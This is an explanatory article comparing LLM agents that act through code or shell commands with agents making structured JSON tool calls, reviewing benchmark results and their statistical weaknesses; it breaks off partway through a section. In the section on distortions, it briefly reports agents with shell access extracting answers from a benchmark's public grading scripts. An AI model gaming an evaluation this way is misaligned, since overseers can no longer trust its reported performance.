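# Code and shell actions versus structured tool calls: what benchmarks show about agent capability

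## What is being compared, and what would a fair comparison hold fixed?

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. Given a task, the model chooses an action, receives the result as text and chooses again, until it gives an answer or exhausts its budget. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), has to recognise the action in that text, carry it out and return the result to the model. The harness also supplies the prompts and controls how much of the history stays in the model's input. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and lists the action interface as one of six harness components.

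The tool interface is the set of actions a harness lets the model take and the form in which the model must express them. Since 2024, researchers have published experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the interface. Some show large gains for agents that write code or type shell commands, and others show almost none. The results differ in good part because the experiments compare different pairs of things.

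### Structured calls, programs and shells

In the most common design the developer writes a catalogue of tools in advance. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments it takes and their types. A tool for reading files might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Return the text of one file",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
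    "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

To use a tool, the model emits a structured tool call containing the tool's name and arguments that fit its schema. The call is usually written in JSON, a text format for nested data. A fixed list of such tools is a typed catalogue. The tools can come from many suppliers, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives outside servers, such as one for GitHub and one for Slack, a standard way to offer typed tools to any agent.

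The model can instead write a program, usually in Python, which the harness executes. This is called a code action. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the early case for it, under the name CodeAct, in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. In programmatic tool calling (PTC), the program may call only the tools in a typed catalogue. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a commercial version, in which the harness turns each tool definition into a Python function and the model writes a script that calls those functions. The script pauses whenever it needs a tool's result and receives that result directly. The model sees only what the script prints.

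A shell is the text interface to an operating system. Each command starts a program, and a pipe, written `|`, feeds the output of one program into the next. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "terminal agents" for systems that make most of their progress through terminal commands and textual feedback. An agent that has only a shell is a bash-only agent, named after Bash, the most common Unix shell.

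Most of these agents still emit JSON. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a harness in which `bash` is a typed tool that takes a command, a time limit and a working directory. But the schema only requires the command to be a string, which can hold any program. A shell therefore differs from a narrow catalogue of tools in how much one action can express, whether or not that action is sent as JSON. The format may still have some effect. SWE-bench's maintainers, who run a public leaderboard for coding agents, warn that scores from the two major versions of their bash-only agent are not necessarily comparable, because the older version extracts commands from plain text and the newer one receives them as tool calls.

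### One small task, three ways

Suppose a folder called `invoices` holds 20 text files of 40 lines each, and one line in each file starts with TOTAL. The task is to find the invoice with the largest total. The catalogue has two tools, `list_files` and `read_file`.

With structured calls the agent lists the folder and then reads the files:

```
{"name": "list_files", "arguments": {"path": "invoices"}}
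{"name": "read_file",  "arguments": {"path": "invoices/inv-01.txt"}}
{"name": "read_file",  "arguments": {"path": "invoices/inv-02.txt"}}
... and 18 more
```

With PTC it writes one program over the same two tools:

```
best = (0, None)
for name in list_files("invoices"):
    for line in read_file("invoices/" + name).splitlines():
        if line.startswith("TOTAL"):
            best = max(best, (float(line.split()[1]), name))
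print(best)
```

In a shell it types one pipeline:

```
grep '^TOTAL' invoices/*.txt | sort -k2 -n | tail -n 1
```

In the table, each output from the model, including the final answer, counts as one turn. The last column counts a line of tool output once for each turn in which the model processes it, because in a simple harness the model's input at every turn includes the whole history so far.

| Interface | Model turns | Lines returned | Lines processed over the run |
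|---|---|---|---|
| Structured calls, one per turn | 22 | 820 | 8,820 |
| Structured calls, all 20 reads in one turn | 3 | 820 | 840 |
| Python program over the same tools | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shell pipeline | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Program or pipeline, after a look at one invoice | 3 | 61 | 121 |

Advocates of code like to show the first row. The second is fairer to structured calls because many current models can issue several calls at once, and the last is fairer to code because a real agent rarely knows a file's layout before opening it. Those two rows take the same number of turns, but they differ in the amount of text and in how the numbers are compared. With structured calls, the model has to find the largest of 20 numbers by reading them, whereas code can use `max` or `sort`. Similarly, in Anthropic's own example, an agent with ordinary calls reads more than 2,000 expense lines to find which of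 20 employees overspent a travel budget, while an agent with PTC sees two or three names.

Code can also do worse here. If one supplier writes "Amount due" where the others write TOTAL, the program and the pipeline both skip that invoice without an error and may return the wrong answer, while a model that reads all 20 files would probably detect the different label. Anthropic advises against PTC when the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results.

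### Composition and reach

The example so far concerns only composition, which means combining several operations in one action with loops, variables, conditions or pipes. PTC and the shell both provide this, and they do it equally well here because the task only requires listing and reading text.

Now suppose that three of the invoices are scanned images. `read_file` returns gibberish for them, and Python code limited to the two catalogue tools can't read them either. An agent with a shell can look for a text-recognition program on the machine, or install one if it has network access. The shell gives the agent greater reach, which is the set of things an interface makes possible, however many steps they take. In their original argument for code, Wang and colleagues separated composition from reach, attributing the first to loops and data flow and the second to the huge stock of existing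 Python packages. An unrestricted code action has both advantages, while PTC has composition but only the catalogue's reach.

A developer can always add a tool to a catalogue, provided someone has foreseen the need for it. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, an enterprise study of office tasks, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 typed tools for one benchmark. Agents with a shell still wrote their own scripts for jobs that none of those tools covered, such as recognising text in PDFs.

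### Three experiments that people run together

When one agent calls a catalogue of tools through JSON and another calls the same catalogue through code, both can do exactly the same things. A difference in success therefore comes from combining several calls in one action or from the model's ease with the format. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. They generated Python functions one for one from the schemas used in the JSON condition and gave both conditions the same number of model calls per task. Wang and colleagues had earlier run a version that allowed only one tool call per action, which left format as the only difference.

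Most studies of coding agents compare a shell with extra tools to a shell alone. Fan and colleagues gave one agent `bash` plus seven dedicated tools for files, search and web pages, gave the other only `bash`, and ran both in the same loop. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for commands designed around a model's needs, makes the same kind of comparison. Both agents can use the full shell, so the result shows what the dedicated tools add to it. However, Fan and colleagues point out that their file tools also refuse edits to unread files and run an automatic code check after each edit, so they measured the effect of the whole interface rather than the number of tools.

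Mak and colleagues compared an agent that had a catalogue of tools but no shell with an agent that had a shell. The first could do only what the developer had listed, while the second could do whatever the machine allowed. The agents therefore differed both in how they could combine actions and in which actions they could take.

If an agent in the coding studies does as well with bash alone as with bash and seven tools, the seven tools add little to bash. This null result doesn't show how well an agent would do with the seven tools and no bash, because both conditions included bash.

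A study that includes PTC can split the catalogue-against-shell difference into parts. With $s$ for the success rate under each interface,

$$s_{\text{shell}} - s_{\text{JSON}} = (s_{\text{PTC}} - s_{\text{JSON}}) + (s_{\text{shell}} - s_{\text{PTC}})$$

The first bracket is the same-catalogue comparison and reflects composition. The second mostly reflects reach, but it also includes the effect of practice, because models have had much more practice with bash than with any particular restricted Python runtime.

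### The gap, and why its size matters

The gap between two interfaces is the success rate with the less restricted one, such as code, minus the success rate with the more restricted one, such as JSON, for the same model, tasks and budget. A positive gap therefore favours code and shells. Gaps are given in percentage points, so success rates of 50% and 40% give a gap of 10 points. The tokens or money used must be reported separately, because the amount can differ greatly between two interfaces that solve equally many tasks.

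A developer who gives an agent a typed catalogue of tools knows in advance everything the agent can do, which isn't possible with a shell. The gap in benchmark scores between the two is therefore how much capability the agent loses by having only narrow tools. Most developers could accept a gap of two points without much thought, but at twenty points, a company that withholds the shell has a noticeably worse product than a competitor that provides one.

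### The main benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real GitHub issues that human annotators checked for clarity and solvability. The agent receives the repository and the issue text and must produce a patch that passes the project's tests. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, has since concluded that its scores do not meaningfully measure software development ability, because the benchmark has design flaws and models had been trained on its material.

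Terminal-Bench gives an agent an end-to-end job in a Linux container, then runs tests on the state of the machine. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives the example of building a kernel from source with a custom message. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 share 89 tasks, but Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of them for version 2.1, so a score means little without its version number.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments, in series or in parallel, and whether it avoids calling a function when it shouldn't. According to Salesforce's summary, version 4 concentrates on agentic settings: web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

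These benchmarks suit different experiments. The BFCL tasks that Patel and colleagues chose score only the calls, so they can compare JSON with code but can't measure what else a shell lets an agent do. Terminal-Bench tasks consist of terminal work, so an agent without a shell would fail mostly because it lacked one. To compare a catalogue of tools with a shell, experimenters need tasks that an agent could plausibly do with either, and office work is the obvious candidate.

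### What can distort the gap

Giving both agents the same budget requires choosing a unit, such as turns, tokens or time. Wang and colleagues stopped every run of their multi-tool test after 10 turns. Under that limit, the invoice task is impossible for an agent that makes one JSON call per turn, since it needs 22 turns, and trivial for one that writes a program. The turn limit alone would make a difference in efficiency show up as a difference in success rate. A token limit would penalise the JSON agent less severely, and a generous time limit might not penalise it at all.

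Limits on machine resources tend to affect agents with shell access more than agents restricted to structured tool calls. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the memory and processor limits. The model scored 6 points higher under the loosest limits than under the strictest. On one statistics task, some models began by installing the standard Python data packages, and under tight limits the container ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. An agent without a shell can't fail this way. Terminal-Bench has since used this work to calibrate version 4.0, which gives every task the same eight-hour limit so that frontier models rarely reach it.

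Prompts are harder to equalise, because each interface needs its own instructions and an experimenter may have spent longer refining one set. Mak and colleagues made the comparison about as fair as anyone can by keeping the model, task text, base prompt and stopping rule the same and adding guidance only where an interface required it.

When typed tools are compared with a shell, the quality of the tool catalogue matters more than any of this. If the catalogue lacks a necessary tool or contains too many, the result looks like a failure of typed tools in general. Anthropic gives the example of five ordinary MCP servers whose 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent has read its task. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts the point at which models start to choose badly at 30 to 50 tools. Anthropic sells a remedy, so the threshold deserves some caution, but a clumsy catalogue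 surely inflates the shell's lead. A test environment that exposes answers also inflates it. While developing their study, Mak and colleagues found agents with shells extracting answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, and had to block the route.

Training can push the gap in either direction. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) lists one file editor that Anthropic's and Qwen's models prefer and another, `apply_patch`, that GPT models prefer, so an identical tool set can favour one family. Patel and colleagues found that three older OpenAI models wrote a backslash and the letter n where their scripts needed a line break. Every multi-line script crashed, and those models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code than with JSON. That difference accurately measures how those models perform through that interface, but it is a poor measure of how much composition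 helps.

Defects in a benchmark may not cancel out even when both interfaces are tested on it. A model that has memorised a fix can probably reproduce it through any interface, which shrinks the gap between them. Scores near the ceiling also shrink the gap. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* shows GPT-6 Astra at 87.4%, which leaves little room to tell two good interfaces apart. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. This gives much more reason to trust the ranking than the size of the gaps between agents.

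Then there is plain chance. Suppose two interfaces face the same $N$ tasks, and $w$ tasks succeed only with the shell while $l$ succeed only with the catalogue. The gap is $(w-l)/N$, and its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{w + l - \frac{(w-l)^2}{N}}$$

With 500 tasks, $w = 40$ and $l = 30$, the gap is 2 points and the standard error is 1.7, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +5. Many studies use fewer tasks. Patel and colleagues used 309 for their main comparison and as few as 31 in side experiments, where some intervals extend more than 14 points either way. They ask readers to trust only the pattern across models.

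Repeating a run shows how much of $w$ and $l$ is luck. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 single-task runs. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They estimate that one agent would solve 53% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 16% in all five. A gap of two or three points between single runs of two interfaces could therefore easily be luck. A gap of twenty points is far larger than this variation, but a missing tool or a mangled line break can also cause a gap that large.

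## Did code beat JSON calls when the idea was first tested?

Code beat JSON on tasks that needed several tools, at least for most of the models that could solve a fair share of them. Wang and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2024 and found a lead of about 20 points for their best model, too large to be luck. However, the same model did better with JSON on single calls. The multi-tool test also limited the JSON agent to one call per turn and ten turns per task, and it is impossible to tell from the published results how much of the lead came from these limits.

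### From programs for reasoning to programs as actions

Researchers had been asking models to write programs for some time, mostly for arithmetic. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) observed that models often break a word problem into the correct steps but then make an arithmetic mistake. They had the model write the steps as a Python program and left the calculation to the interpreter. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the code model Codex scored 15 points higher with this method than PaLM-540B, a much larger model that reasoned in prose. Program of Thoughts, a method from the same period, worked similarly. Other groups had models write programs to control robots or play Minecraft.

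In most of this work, the model wrote one program, and the task counted as failed if that program failed. CodeAct instead let the model write a few lines of Python, see the output or error message, and use it to write the next few lines. An earlier system called TaskWeaver also used code as actions, but according to Wang and colleagues it offered only a few worked examples, so the quantitative evidence starts with CodeAct.

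Besides composition and Python's packages, the CodeAct paper gives two other reasons to expect code to win: models have read a lot of code in training, and error messages help them correct themselves. The first experiment tests familiarity with code, and the second tests composition. For packages and error messages, the paper only demonstrates an agent downloading a table, fitting a regression and plotting the result, without testing a JSON agent on the same task. CodeAct therefore provides evidence about format and composition, but very little about reach.

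### Single calls

The first experiment used API-Bank, an existing benchmark of tool calls, and asked each of 17 models for exactly one call per question, so that only the format could make a difference. There were three formats. For a tool that adds a calendar entry they look roughly like this:

```
AddAgenda(content="Dentist", time="2024-03-05 09:00")

{"action": "AddAgenda", "content": "Dentist", "time": "2024-03-05 09:00"}

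Action: AddAgenda, content: Dentist, time: 2024-03-05 09:00
```

The experimenters ran each call and compared its output with the output of the correct call. Code was the best format for 8 of the 17 models, JSON for 5 and plain text for 4.

All five JSON wins came from closed models, which are available only through their vendors. OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview, for instance, got 82.7% of calls right in JSON and 76.7% in code. The open models did badly with JSON, some of them very badly. Llama-2-13b-chat scored 8.5% with JSON and 38.1% with code.

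Wang and colleagues attribute the open models' results to their long exposure to code. But Llama-2-13b-chat scored 37.3% with plain text, almost the same as with code, and across the eight open models text won as often as code did. If familiarity with Python explained the results, code should have beaten an improvised text format that no model had practised. It seems more likely that these models were bad at JSON than that they were especially good at Python. Wang and colleagues suggest that vendors had already fine-tuned the closed models to produce JSON, which would fit the pattern but can't be checked from this experiment.

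### Many calls

For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, M3ToolEval, because they knew of no existing one that had tasks requiring several tools and accepted all three formats. Its 82 tasks cover web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. Each domain has its own hand-written tools, and the prompt contains no worked examples.

One browsing task asks for the current price of an item called Legendary Wand. The tools include `view`, which returns the visible part of a page, and `scroll_down`, which moves down and returns the next part. If the item is far down a long page, a code agent could find it in one action:

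```
page = view()
for _ in range(20):
    if "Legendary Wand" in page:
        break
    page = scroll_down()
print(page)
```

In each turn, an agent either acts or proposes an answer. The run ends when an answer exactly matches the correct one or after ten turns. A JSON agent has to use a turn for every scroll.

The table gives the success rates and average turns for ten of the 17 models, ordered by success rate with JSON. The gap is the success rate with code minus the success rate with JSON, in percentage points.

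| Model | JSON | Code | Gap | Text | Turns: JSON / code / text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 56.1% | 67.1% | +11.0 | 45.1% | 7.6 / 6.6 / 8.0 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 52.4% | 74.4% | +22.0 | 53.7% | 7.6 / 5.5 / 7.7 |
| claude-2 | 39.0% | 54.9% | +15.9 | 29.3% | 8.3 / 7.2 / 8.5 |
| claude-instant-1 | 31.7% | 20.7% | −11.0 | 24.4% | 8.6 / 8.8 / 8.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 26.8% | 51.2% | +24.4 | 20.7% | 8.8 / 7.0 / 9.2 |
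| gemini-pro | 19.5% | 22.0% | +2.5 | 11.0% | 9.1 / 8.8 / 9.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 18.3% | 20.7% | +2.4 | 7.3% | 9.0 / 9.2 / 9.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 15.9% | 29.3% | +13.4 | 14.6% | 9.0 / 8.4 / 9.0 |
| lemur-70b-chat-v1 | 15.9% | 13.4% | −2.5 | 12.2% | 9.3 / 9.1 / 9.4 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 3.7% | 11.0% | +7.3 | 3.7% | 9.8 / 9.1 / 9.8 |

The paper counts code as the best format for 12 of the 17 models. Two of those are ties between all three formats, one at 4.9% and one at zero, which leaves ten outright wins. Several of these wins are tiny. One task is worth 1.2 points, and CodeLlama-34b's win came from solving two tasks instead of none. On average, code leads JSON by 5 points across all 17 models and by 9 points across the nine closed models.

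With code, gpt-4-1106-preview scored 6 points lower than with JSON when it had to make one call, and 22 points higher when it had to make many. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so one can't simply add the two figures. But the model handled single calls better in JSON, so greater familiarity with Python can hardly explain its lead on long tasks. That lead must come from something about combining calls, or from the number of turns this saves.

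Claude-instant-1, an early Anthropic model, was an exception. It solved 26 M3ToolEval tasks with JSON and only 17 with code, even though it did better with code on API-Bank (75.2% of calls correct, against 64.9% with JSON). Perhaps it could write a correct Python call but not a correct Python program. The M3ToolEval result could also be chance, because there were so few tasks that the interval for code's score minus JSON's runs from about −24 to +2 points.

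### How firm is "up to 20%"?

The paper's abstract claims a success rate "up to 20% higher" for code. That figure comes from gpt-4-1106-preview, which scored 74.4% with code and 53.7% with text, its next-best format, a difference of 20.7 percentage points. It isn't the maximum that "up to" implies, because gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 scored 24.4 points higher with code than with JSON, its next-best format.

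In tasks, the code agent solved 61 of 82 and the text agent 44. If one treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.744 \times 0.256 + 0.537 \times 0.463}{82}} \approx 0.073$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 14.3 points, so the 95% interval for code's advantage runs from about 6 to 35 points. Code was very probably better for this model on tasks of this kind, but its advantage could be modest or large.

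Both agents faced the same 82 tasks, so the samples aren't really independent. The formula for paired results requires the number of tasks that only one agent solved. The published table gives only totals, but these limit how narrow or wide the interval can be. If the code agent solved everything the text agent solved and 17 more tasks, the interval narrows to about 12 to 30 points. If the text agent instead solved all 21 tasks that the code agent failed, the interval widens to about 3 to 39 points, which still excludes zero.

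The evidence from most of the other models is much weaker. With the independent formula, the interval for the gap between code and JSON excludes zero for only four of the 17 models: gpt-4-1106-preview, both versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, and claude-2. All four gaps favour code, but for claude-2 and the later gpt-3.5-turbo the lower end of the interval is less than one point above zero.

The companion claim, "up to 30% fewer actions", also rests on gpt-4-1106-preview, which averaged 5.5 turns with code, 7.7 with text and 7.6 with JSON. Part of this saving could come from failing less often, since a failed run normally lasts all ten turns and raises the average. If every failure took ten turns, the model needed about 4.0 turns per solved task with code and 5.4 with JSON, which is still a saving of about a quarter. That assumption can't hold for every model, since Llama-2-7b-chat solved nothing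 with code and still averaged 8.9 turns. Even so, the code agent does seem to have solved tasks in fewer turns. It may not have used fewer tokens, which the comparison doesn't count, because a turn that contains a program is usually longer than one that contains a single call.

### What kind of JSON was this?

Most products today use native function calling, in which a developer passes tool schemas to the vendor's API and the model replies in a call format the vendor trained it to use. The JSON agent in M3ToolEval instead worked from a text prompt, reproduced in the paper's appendix, that listed the tools by number. To call one, it had to type a JSON object with the tool's name and a list of arguments between the words "Action:" and "End Action". Each tool's description included a Python signature, such as `scroll_down() -> str`, which the code agent could copy almost unchanged but the JSON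 agent had to translate.

The JSON prompt also limited the model to one tool call at a time. With the ten-turn limit, this allowed at most nine tool calls and an answer, so the JSON agent could not complete tasks that needed more calls. A native interface that accepts several calls in one turn would have removed much of this handicap for independent calls, such as looking up the same product in five shops. It would have helped less when each call depended on the previous result.

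An agent that finishes sooner also gets more chances to correct a wrong answer, because the benchmark tells it when an answer is wrong and lets it try again while it has turns left. In one transcript, a fine-tuned Llama-2 model is looking for the price of the Legendary Wand. It answers 12.34, which is the prompt's own example of how to format a number, and when that is rejected, it tries 123.45 and then 1234.56. Guessing didn't help there, but a stronger model that gets a wrong answer on turn four can use the other six turns to find its mistake.

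The code agent could also use Python's built-in functions for sorting, dates and text, which the JSON agent lacked unless a tool provided them. This gives code a small advantage in what it can do, in addition to its advantage in combining tool calls.

All of these choices favour code, and I expect a fairer JSON agent would have narrowed the gap, though it's unclear by how much. A second run with a limit of 30 turns would have answered much of that question. But the code agent also worked from a short prompt with no demonstrations, so it wasn't carefully tuned while the JSON agent was neglected. The experiment showed that when turns are scarce, a prompted model that can write programs beats a prompted model that can make only one call at a time. This was useful to know because many agents in early 2024 made one call at a time, but it doesn't show that code would beat native function calling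 with parallel calls.

### Does the gain grow with capability?

Wang and colleagues also say that the gains widen as models become more capable. This is their most consequential claim, because if it held, withholding code from an agent would sacrifice more performance with every new model.

Some pairs in the table support it. Claude-2 gained 15.9 points from code, while the smaller claude-instant-1 lost 11.0, and gpt-4-1106-preview gained twice as much as the earlier gpt-4-0613. But gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 had the largest gain, more than double that of gpt-4-0613, even though gpt-4-0613 outscored it in every format. Below the top four or five models, the gaps follow no clear order.

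The gap between formats is small for the weakest models mostly because their scores are so low. None of the eight open models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and two success rates near zero can't be far apart. Including these models makes the gap appear to grow with capability, whatever the real relationship is. Ranking the models by their score with code would create the same bias, because the gap is calculated from that score.

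The data fit a threshold in model ability better than a steady rise in the benefit of code actions. A model has to be good enough to write a short program that runs and does what the task requires. Below that level, being able to write programs helps little and may even hurt. These results don't show whether models above the threshold gain more as they improve, or whether the pattern holds for models with much more training in tool calls. Wang and colleagues also went on to fine-tune two small models on code actions, which changes the comparison again.

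### The smolagents results

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, soon made code the preferred action format in its agent library, *smolagents*. The documentation describes two kinds of agent: `CodeAgent` writes Python that calls tools, and `ToolCallingAgent` makes the usual JSON or text calls. Since the library has both, it should be a good place to repeat the CodeAct experiment.

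The published evidence is thin, though. In a results table from Hugging Face, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model trained for programming, scored 21.9% as a code agent and 18.8% as a tool-calling agent on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes GAIA's hardest questions as requiring several steps of reasoning and tool use. The GAIA scores in the table are multiples of 1/32, so the test set apparently had 32 questions, which would mean the code agent answered seven correctly and the tool-calling agent six.

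The same table shows much larger differences between "code" and a condition called "vanilla". On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B scores 30% with vanilla and 76% with code. Vanilla seems to be the plain model without tools, so the 46-point difference measures the benefit of adding a Python interpreter, not the advantage of code over JSON calls. An agent that made JSON calls to a good calculator might have gained much of it too.

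The question sets were small by design. Gradion AI's *Evaluation results*, a test of another code-based agent, borrowed two sets from the smolagents team and describes them as selections from GAIA, MATH and two other benchmarks, chosen mainly for a quick comparison between models. A one-question difference on such a small set is consistent with a large advantage for code, no advantage, or a disadvantage. Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, still advertises that agents that write code take 30% fewer steps. That figure was the best case in CodeAct and came from a 2023 model.

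CodeAct compared code with JSON on an existing benchmark, API-Bank, using 17 models from several vendors. Patel and colleagues, who ran their own comparison on 14 models in 2026, are therefore a little unfair when they complain that nobody before them had compared the two on a standard benchmark across several model families. But the API-Bank experiment allowed only single calls, where code had no general advantage. The advantage appeared in tasks with many calls, which were tested only on CodeAct's own benchmark of 82 tasks.

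## Does code still beat JSON now that models are trained for tool calls?

Code still beats JSON for most current models, but only by a few points, and mostly on tests that make little use of code's strengths. JSON agents in 2026 have native tool calls and can make many of them in one turn, so they are a much stronger baseline than the JSON agent in CodeAct. Code's token savings are better documented than its accuracy gains. On tasks with many calls or large results, vendors have measured savings of roughly 25% to 40%, well short of the 98% or more that they advertise.

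### How programmatic tool calling works

For PTC, the harness turns each schema in the catalogue into a stub, a short function that has the tool's name and arguments but does none of the work itself. The `read_file` tool from the invoice example might become:

```
def read_file(path: str) -> str:
    """Return the text of one file."""
    return send_to_harness("read_file", {"path": path})
```

The harness runs the model's script in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the script can do little or nothing besides call tools. When the script reaches `read_file`, it pauses while the harness performs the real call. Once the script ends, the model receives the printed output, or the error message if the script crashed, and can then answer or write another script.

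Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a version in which the sandbox runs on Anthropic's servers and the tools run on the developer's. Every call from the sandbox reaches the developer as an ordinary typed request, labelled with the script that made it, so the developer can check or refuse it. The developer also decides whether the model may call each tool directly, from code, or both. One drawback is that PTC doesn't work with strict mode, which makes a tool's arguments match its schema.

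OpenAI and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offer similar systems in other languages. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a JavaScript runtime without packages, direct network access or a general file system, so a script can affect the outside world only through the listed tools. Cloudflare's version, introduced in September 2025, converts MCP schemas into TypeScript. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* argued at the time that models write code better than they make tool calls because they have seen code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of calls. It gave no figures to support this. If the argument is right, code should work better than JSON even when a task needs only one call.

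### Fourteen models on one benchmark

In August 2026, Patel and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers ran the broadest comparison so far. They gave 14 models 309 entries from eight categories of BFCL v4, once with native JSON calls and once with PTC. Each entry contains a request, such as finding the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5, and one or more function schemas. A model passes if it calls every required function with the right arguments. Each function is a stub that only returns the arguments it received, and a scorer compares them with an answer key.

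PTC matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. Each gap in the table is the PTC score minus the JSON score, in percentage points. The last three columns give the gaps in smaller tests of long chains, many parallel calls and a crowded catalogue, with the number of entries in brackets.

| Model | JSON | PTC | Gap | Chains (52) | Parallel (32) | 128 schemas (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 | −15.4 | 0 | −9.7 |
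| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% | +1.3 | −1.9 | 0 | −12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | +6.5 | +1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0 | +13.4 | 0 | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | +1.6 | +15.4 | 0 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | −26.9 | −5.8 | 0 | −16.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | −19.8 | −57.7 | −6.3 | −16.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% | +1.6 | +11.6 | +9.4 | +6.5 |
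| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | +4.6 | 0 | +25.0 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 | +3.9 | 0 | −6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | +2.6 | −3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% | +4.2 | +9.6 | 0 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | +10.6 | −5.8 | +3.1 | +9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | +10.6 | −1.9 | 0 | +9.6 |

In the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra gained the most from code, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same with code and JSON, and GPT-4o scored almost 27 points lower with code. Averaged over all 14 models, code is slightly behind JSON, at 77.0% against 78.6%. Without the three models with large losses, code leads by 4.3 points.

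If we treat each model's two scores as independent samples, only Sol, Terra and, barely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 have gains whose 95% intervals exclude zero. Still, ten of the eleven models gained and the other tied, which looks like more than luck. But all the models faced the same 309 entries, so a few entries that happen to favour code could raise all their code scores.

The gains of Sol and Terra also come in large part from poor scores with JSON. Sol scored almost ten points lower with JSON than the 2024 model GPT-4o, and its score with code is about the same as GPT-4o's with JSON. OpenAI's newest models seem unlikely to have become that much worse at function calls. They might add optional arguments or answer easy questions without making a call, and a strict scorer would mark either as an error. The published results don't show whether this happened, but they make it hard to attribute the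 10.6 points to a benefit of code.

### The three large losses

All three large losses have the same cause, the mangled line breaks. In this experiment, even a PTC script reaches the harness inside a structured call, as a string. JSON doesn't allow a raw line break in a string, so the sender has to write a backslash and the letter n, and the receiver turns the pair back into a line break. Scripts from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini arrived with the pair still in them, probably because the models had escaped it twice:

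```
import json\nfrom stubs import square_area\nprint(json.dumps(square_area(side=5)))
```

Python reads this as one line with a stray backslash and reports a syntax error. Scripts that fit on one line avoid the error, which explains how these models still passed more than half of the entries.

Patel and colleagues interpret the fault as a capability gap that later generations have closed. They note that the same prompt, which explicitly asks for real line breaks, worked for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model. But GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5-nano and still has the fault, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The fault also depends on the test. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini had perfect scores with code in the parallel test, where a script may have to make 48 calls. In the chaining test, which Patel and colleagues say always needs multi-line scripts, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better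 with code than with JSON, and only GPT-4.1's score collapsed.

The difference may come from how the harness receives the script. In the published example for the main test, the script is inside a shell command, `python3 -c '...'`, within the JSON string. In the examples for chaining and parallel calls, the model passes its script directly to a tool named `execute_python`, which removes a layer of quoting. If so, the fault comes mostly from the way the script is passed, at least for two of the three models.

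The harness also scored the first script and ended the run, so the model had no chance to fix a syntax error. An ordinary agent would have seen the error and could have tried again, losing a turn but not necessarily the task. A developer who plans to use PTC with one of these models should test for the problem first, but the three losses are very weak evidence about the value of composition.

### Many calls at once

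In BFCL's parallel categories, PTC scored lower than JSON, by 14.1 points on average in the two hand-written categories and by 9.3 points in the two taken from real users' queries. These results are surprising because a program should help most when a task needs many independent calls, and because PTC matched or beat JSON for 13 of 14 models in the separate parallel test.

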